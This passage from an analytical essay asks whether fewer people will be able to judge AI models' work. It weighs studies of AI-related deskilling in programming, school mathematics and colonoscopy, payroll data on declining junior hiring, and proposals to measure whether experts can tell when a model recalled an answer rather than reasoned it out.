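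The overall excess is tiny, at about 24 more correct classifications than expected from guessing. Flipping a coin 2,680 times would do at least that well nearly one time in five, so the pooled result depends heavily on the particular test the researchers used. Simple statistical programs provide stronger evidence of a real difference. They used nine measurable features and were right 67% to 70% of the time. The most useful feature was the length of the solution relative to the problem. The professors' problems tended to require more reasoning for each word of set-up.

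This study was about who wrote a problem, not how a model solved one, so it is only an analogy for detecting recall. But it suggests that pooling judgments reveals a general tendency better than it settles an individual case. If each judge were right 50.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote would need about 8,400 judges to be right about one problem 95% of the time. If each were right 60% of the time, it would need fewer than 70. Pooling therefore requires either very many judges or fairly good ones, and both may be scarce near the models' limit.

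### Questions that need no specialist

What is difficult for models often differs from what is difficult for people, but the scarcity argument treats the two as the same. The altered riddles, for example, were easier on average for people than for the models. ARC-AGI puzzles need no special training, and anyone can check a random ten-digit sum with a calculator. Burnham also mentions testing how well a model plays a newly released popular video game.

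The second premise is about measuring which model is more capable, and a question that every model answers correctly can't help with that. Easy questions can still help show how a model gets its answers, provided that recall and reasoning would lead to different answers. These tests also become useless over time, as ARC-AGI-3 very nearly has, but writing new ones doesn't require one of the world's few leading specialists.

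It is less clear how far the results carry over. Adamczewski doubts that success in a new game would reveal much about how a model would do as a temporary office worker. Someone who wants to rely on a model for medical questions would therefore do better to test it on those. This takes a doctor, but not necessarily an exceptional one. The doctor could change one detail in a well-known teaching case so that the usual diagnosis no longer fits, and see whether the model's answer changes.

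## Whether fewer people will learn to judge

A doctor who can alter a teaching case so that the usual diagnosis no longer fits has learned to do so over years of practice. A second argument for scarcity is that fewer people will get such practice. The argument from models' rising ability works even if the number of experts stays the same, but this one predicts that the number will fall. It has four premises:

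1. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing such work, including the easier parts that models can now do.
2. People who hand that work to a model learn less, and those who already have the skill may lose some of it.
3. Employers hire fewer beginners to do the work.
4. Nothing makes up for these losses, such as better teaching or higher pay for good judges.

The first premise is a common view of how people learn. Researchers have run experiments on the second and collected payroll data on the third. The fourth is a forecast.

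Mathematics fits the first premise fairly well. Kolda writes that First Proof's opening problems would normally need at least a graduate student with specialist knowledge. The best systems now solve most problems of this kind, so a student could hand them much of the work that used to serve as training. This does not show whether students who did so would become worse judges.

### Programmers learning a new library

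In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomised trial they ran at Anthropic with 52 programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without using AI.

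Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is probably the skill closest to judging a model's work. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

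The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
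| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the people who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the programmers without AI. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember months later.

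In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. Advice to practise without AI may therefore not preserve many skills by itself.

### School mathematics and logic puzzles

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. While practising mathematics, some students used a plain version of GPT-4, some used a tutor version that guided them through the steps, and the rest had no AI. The plain version raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor version's safeguards largely prevented this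 loss.

Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. This overconfidence could matter as much for judging as the lost skill, because a referee who wrongly believes they can follow a proof does more harm than one who declines to review it.

Logic puzzles are closer to reasoning in general. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when they had to give up less to get it. Some of the difference may have arisen because people who were struggling were more likely to ask, although the first round measured each person's starting skill.

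All three experiments support the second premise for people who let AI do the work. None tracked learners long enough to show which of them became experts.

### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

If AI only slowed the training of beginners, the number of experts would take years to fall. The effect would come much sooner if existing experts lost skill. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

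Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards they used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after exposure to AI.

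There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole fall. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London questions whether they could have lost skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. He also notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

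The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%, although such software has usually raised detection in randomised trials. The fall in detection without AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the earlier and later patients may have differed in other ways.

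A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
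|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The results don't rule out a modest loss among the experienced doctors, but they show no sign of one as large as the one in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether, so any loss may disappear once doctors stop using it. That would be better than forgetting, since an expert who has become less attentive can start paying attention again. But it would help little in a profession where people use AI every day and only occasionally have to judge something without it.

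The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and one might expect them to have improved in that time. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used the software, so it can't show whether the software slowed their learning.

### Jobs for beginners

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest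 (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the change comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

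Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as patterns, not as estimates of what AI has caused. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some economists think the pattern has little to do with AI.

Remote work is one rival explanation. If beginners are harder to train when they work from home, employers might hire fewer of them for office jobs, which are often the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using Lambert and Schindler's data on remote work by occupation, and the gap remained. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though data for a whole occupation may miss differences between junior and senior staff.

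The gap also does not mean that many young people have lost their jobs. In the same records, total employment of 22–25-year-olds was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the fall in more exposed ones.

The number of people who can judge a model's work depends partly on which junior jobs disappear. The exposed occupations include software development and customer service. A junior developer may eventually learn to judge a model's code, but few customer service jobs lead to that kind of expertise. Payroll records also don't show how many people are starting doctorates in mathematics.

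### How quickly a hiring gap would reduce the number of experts

Suppose that people take ten years to become experts and then work as experts for another 30. If 19% fewer people start each year, the number of experts will stay the same for the first ten years, then be about 6% lower after 20 years and 19% lower after 40. If each beginner also becomes a fifth less likely to reach expert level because they hand over too much work, the number of experts will eventually fall by 35% (1 − 0.81 × 0.8).

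The calculation is simplified, and the payroll gap measures employment rather than the number of people starting out. But the calculation suggests that having fewer beginners would reduce the supply of judges slowly. If models keep improving at close to their recent rate, far more experts will fall behind the models long before the shortage of beginners is noticed.

A slow decline would also be slow to reverse, because an employer who discovered a shortage of experts in 2040 would need people who had started work around 2030.

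### What mathematicians say about training

Kolda thinks a mathematician's main role will be judgement, by which she means deciding which questions to ask and which theorems to prove. This takes experience, so she describes an adviser's main job as helping a beginner choose a problem. She expects mathematicians to use AI as a tool without being replaced by it. But students will still need to get that experience somewhere, and solving smaller problems has been one way to get it.

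Other mathematicians are less sure what to tell students. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid says a main reason for First Proof was to be able to tell young people what the field will look like in a few years.

Daniel Litt expects that in five years he will be doing his best mathematics, with the help of AI. He imagines a library where superintelligent machines have already written every possible proof, and says mathematicians would be thrilled to explore it because their job is to understand things. If he is right, students would still have a reason to learn to read proofs closely, even if they seldom had to write new ones. But Litt also warns that the profession's institutions are not adapting to what is coming. None of the three predicts that there will be fewer mathematicians.

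### Whether AI tutoring could produce more experts

Someone who accepts all the evidence about lost learning might still reject the fourth premise. A good human tutor is expensive, while a model can explain a proof or a piece of code at any hour to anyone with an internet connection. Even if some users learn less, the number of experts might rise because many more people could study a subject.

The trials offer limited support for this. Bastani and colleagues' tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its main benefit in the exam was avoiding the harm caused by the plain version. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but once it was removed they did not do significantly better than before. However, these trials compared learning with AI to ordinary training. The case for tutoring depends more on people who would otherwise have had no teacher, and none of the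 trials studied them.

AI seems to widen what people can produce. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described doing work with AI that had been beyond their reach. These are the developers' own accounts, and their employer sells AI tools. Choudhuri also argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgement. Similarly, Liam Price got a proof of Erdős problem 1196 from a model, but an expert had to interpret it.

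How people use AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it, and tests without AI can show who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. On Codeforces, people who have AI do their practice for them can produce programs as good as those of people who use it to practise better. The patterns fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who used AI to support their practice and exclude those who used it as a substitute. A supervised test of this kind can identify capable judges and give learners a reason to do the work themselves, but it cannot make up for a lack of people who want to do that work.

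### Whether demand will raise the supply of judges

If good judges become scarce, employers should pay them more, and higher pay should attract more people. In Esposito and Zhang's data, clients already pay extra for the hardest evaluation work. In the ADP records, employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers, especially experienced ones. Experienced workers have also gained in occupations that depend on knowledge people acquire through practice.

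But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that most of the adjustment so far has been in employment, not base pay, so there is little sign yet of a broad rise in wages that would draw people into long training. An employer also bears the cost of training a beginner, whom a competitor can then hire, so each employer may prefer to recruit experienced people and leave the training to others. Demand should eventually lead more people to train, but this may happen too late if training takes ten years.

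### Whether earlier tools are a good guide

Shen and Tamkin mention two earlier cases. Factory robots moved workers from manual labour to supervision, and accounting software moved accountants from calculation to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. In each case some skills became less common, but expertise survived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people stayed employed and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because human abilities are general.

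*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that this history depends on the rarely stated assumption that the process of acquiring skills stayed intact. A calculator does the arithmetic in a word problem, but the student still has to decide what to calculate. A language model can do both and explain the answer, so a student can hand over the whole exercise, which few earlier tools allowed.

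That is a reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern will break. The paper argues that nobody could currently tell if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, because controlled experiments measure learning in small groups, while the companies' usage data covers many people but doesn't show what they learn.

### The skill that nobody has tracked

No published study appears to have measured whether people are getting better or worse at telling whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors spot growths, the programming trial measured knowledge of one library, and the payroll data covers the number of jobs. Golub and colleagues tested a different skill, and they tested it only once.

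There is also no baseline for measuring a decline, because nobody knows how good experts are at this today. Even Kolda relied on the similarity between two models' solutions when she judged answers to her own problem.

Researchers could start with a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3, and search that data for equivalents of each question. They could then ask specialists and students which of the model's correct answers it had probably recalled. They could repeat the test every few years with new groups and record how much each person had relied on AI during their own training. Finding an equivalent in the data would not prove that the model had recalled the answer, so they would also need paired models like the ones Singh trained for LeakScale.
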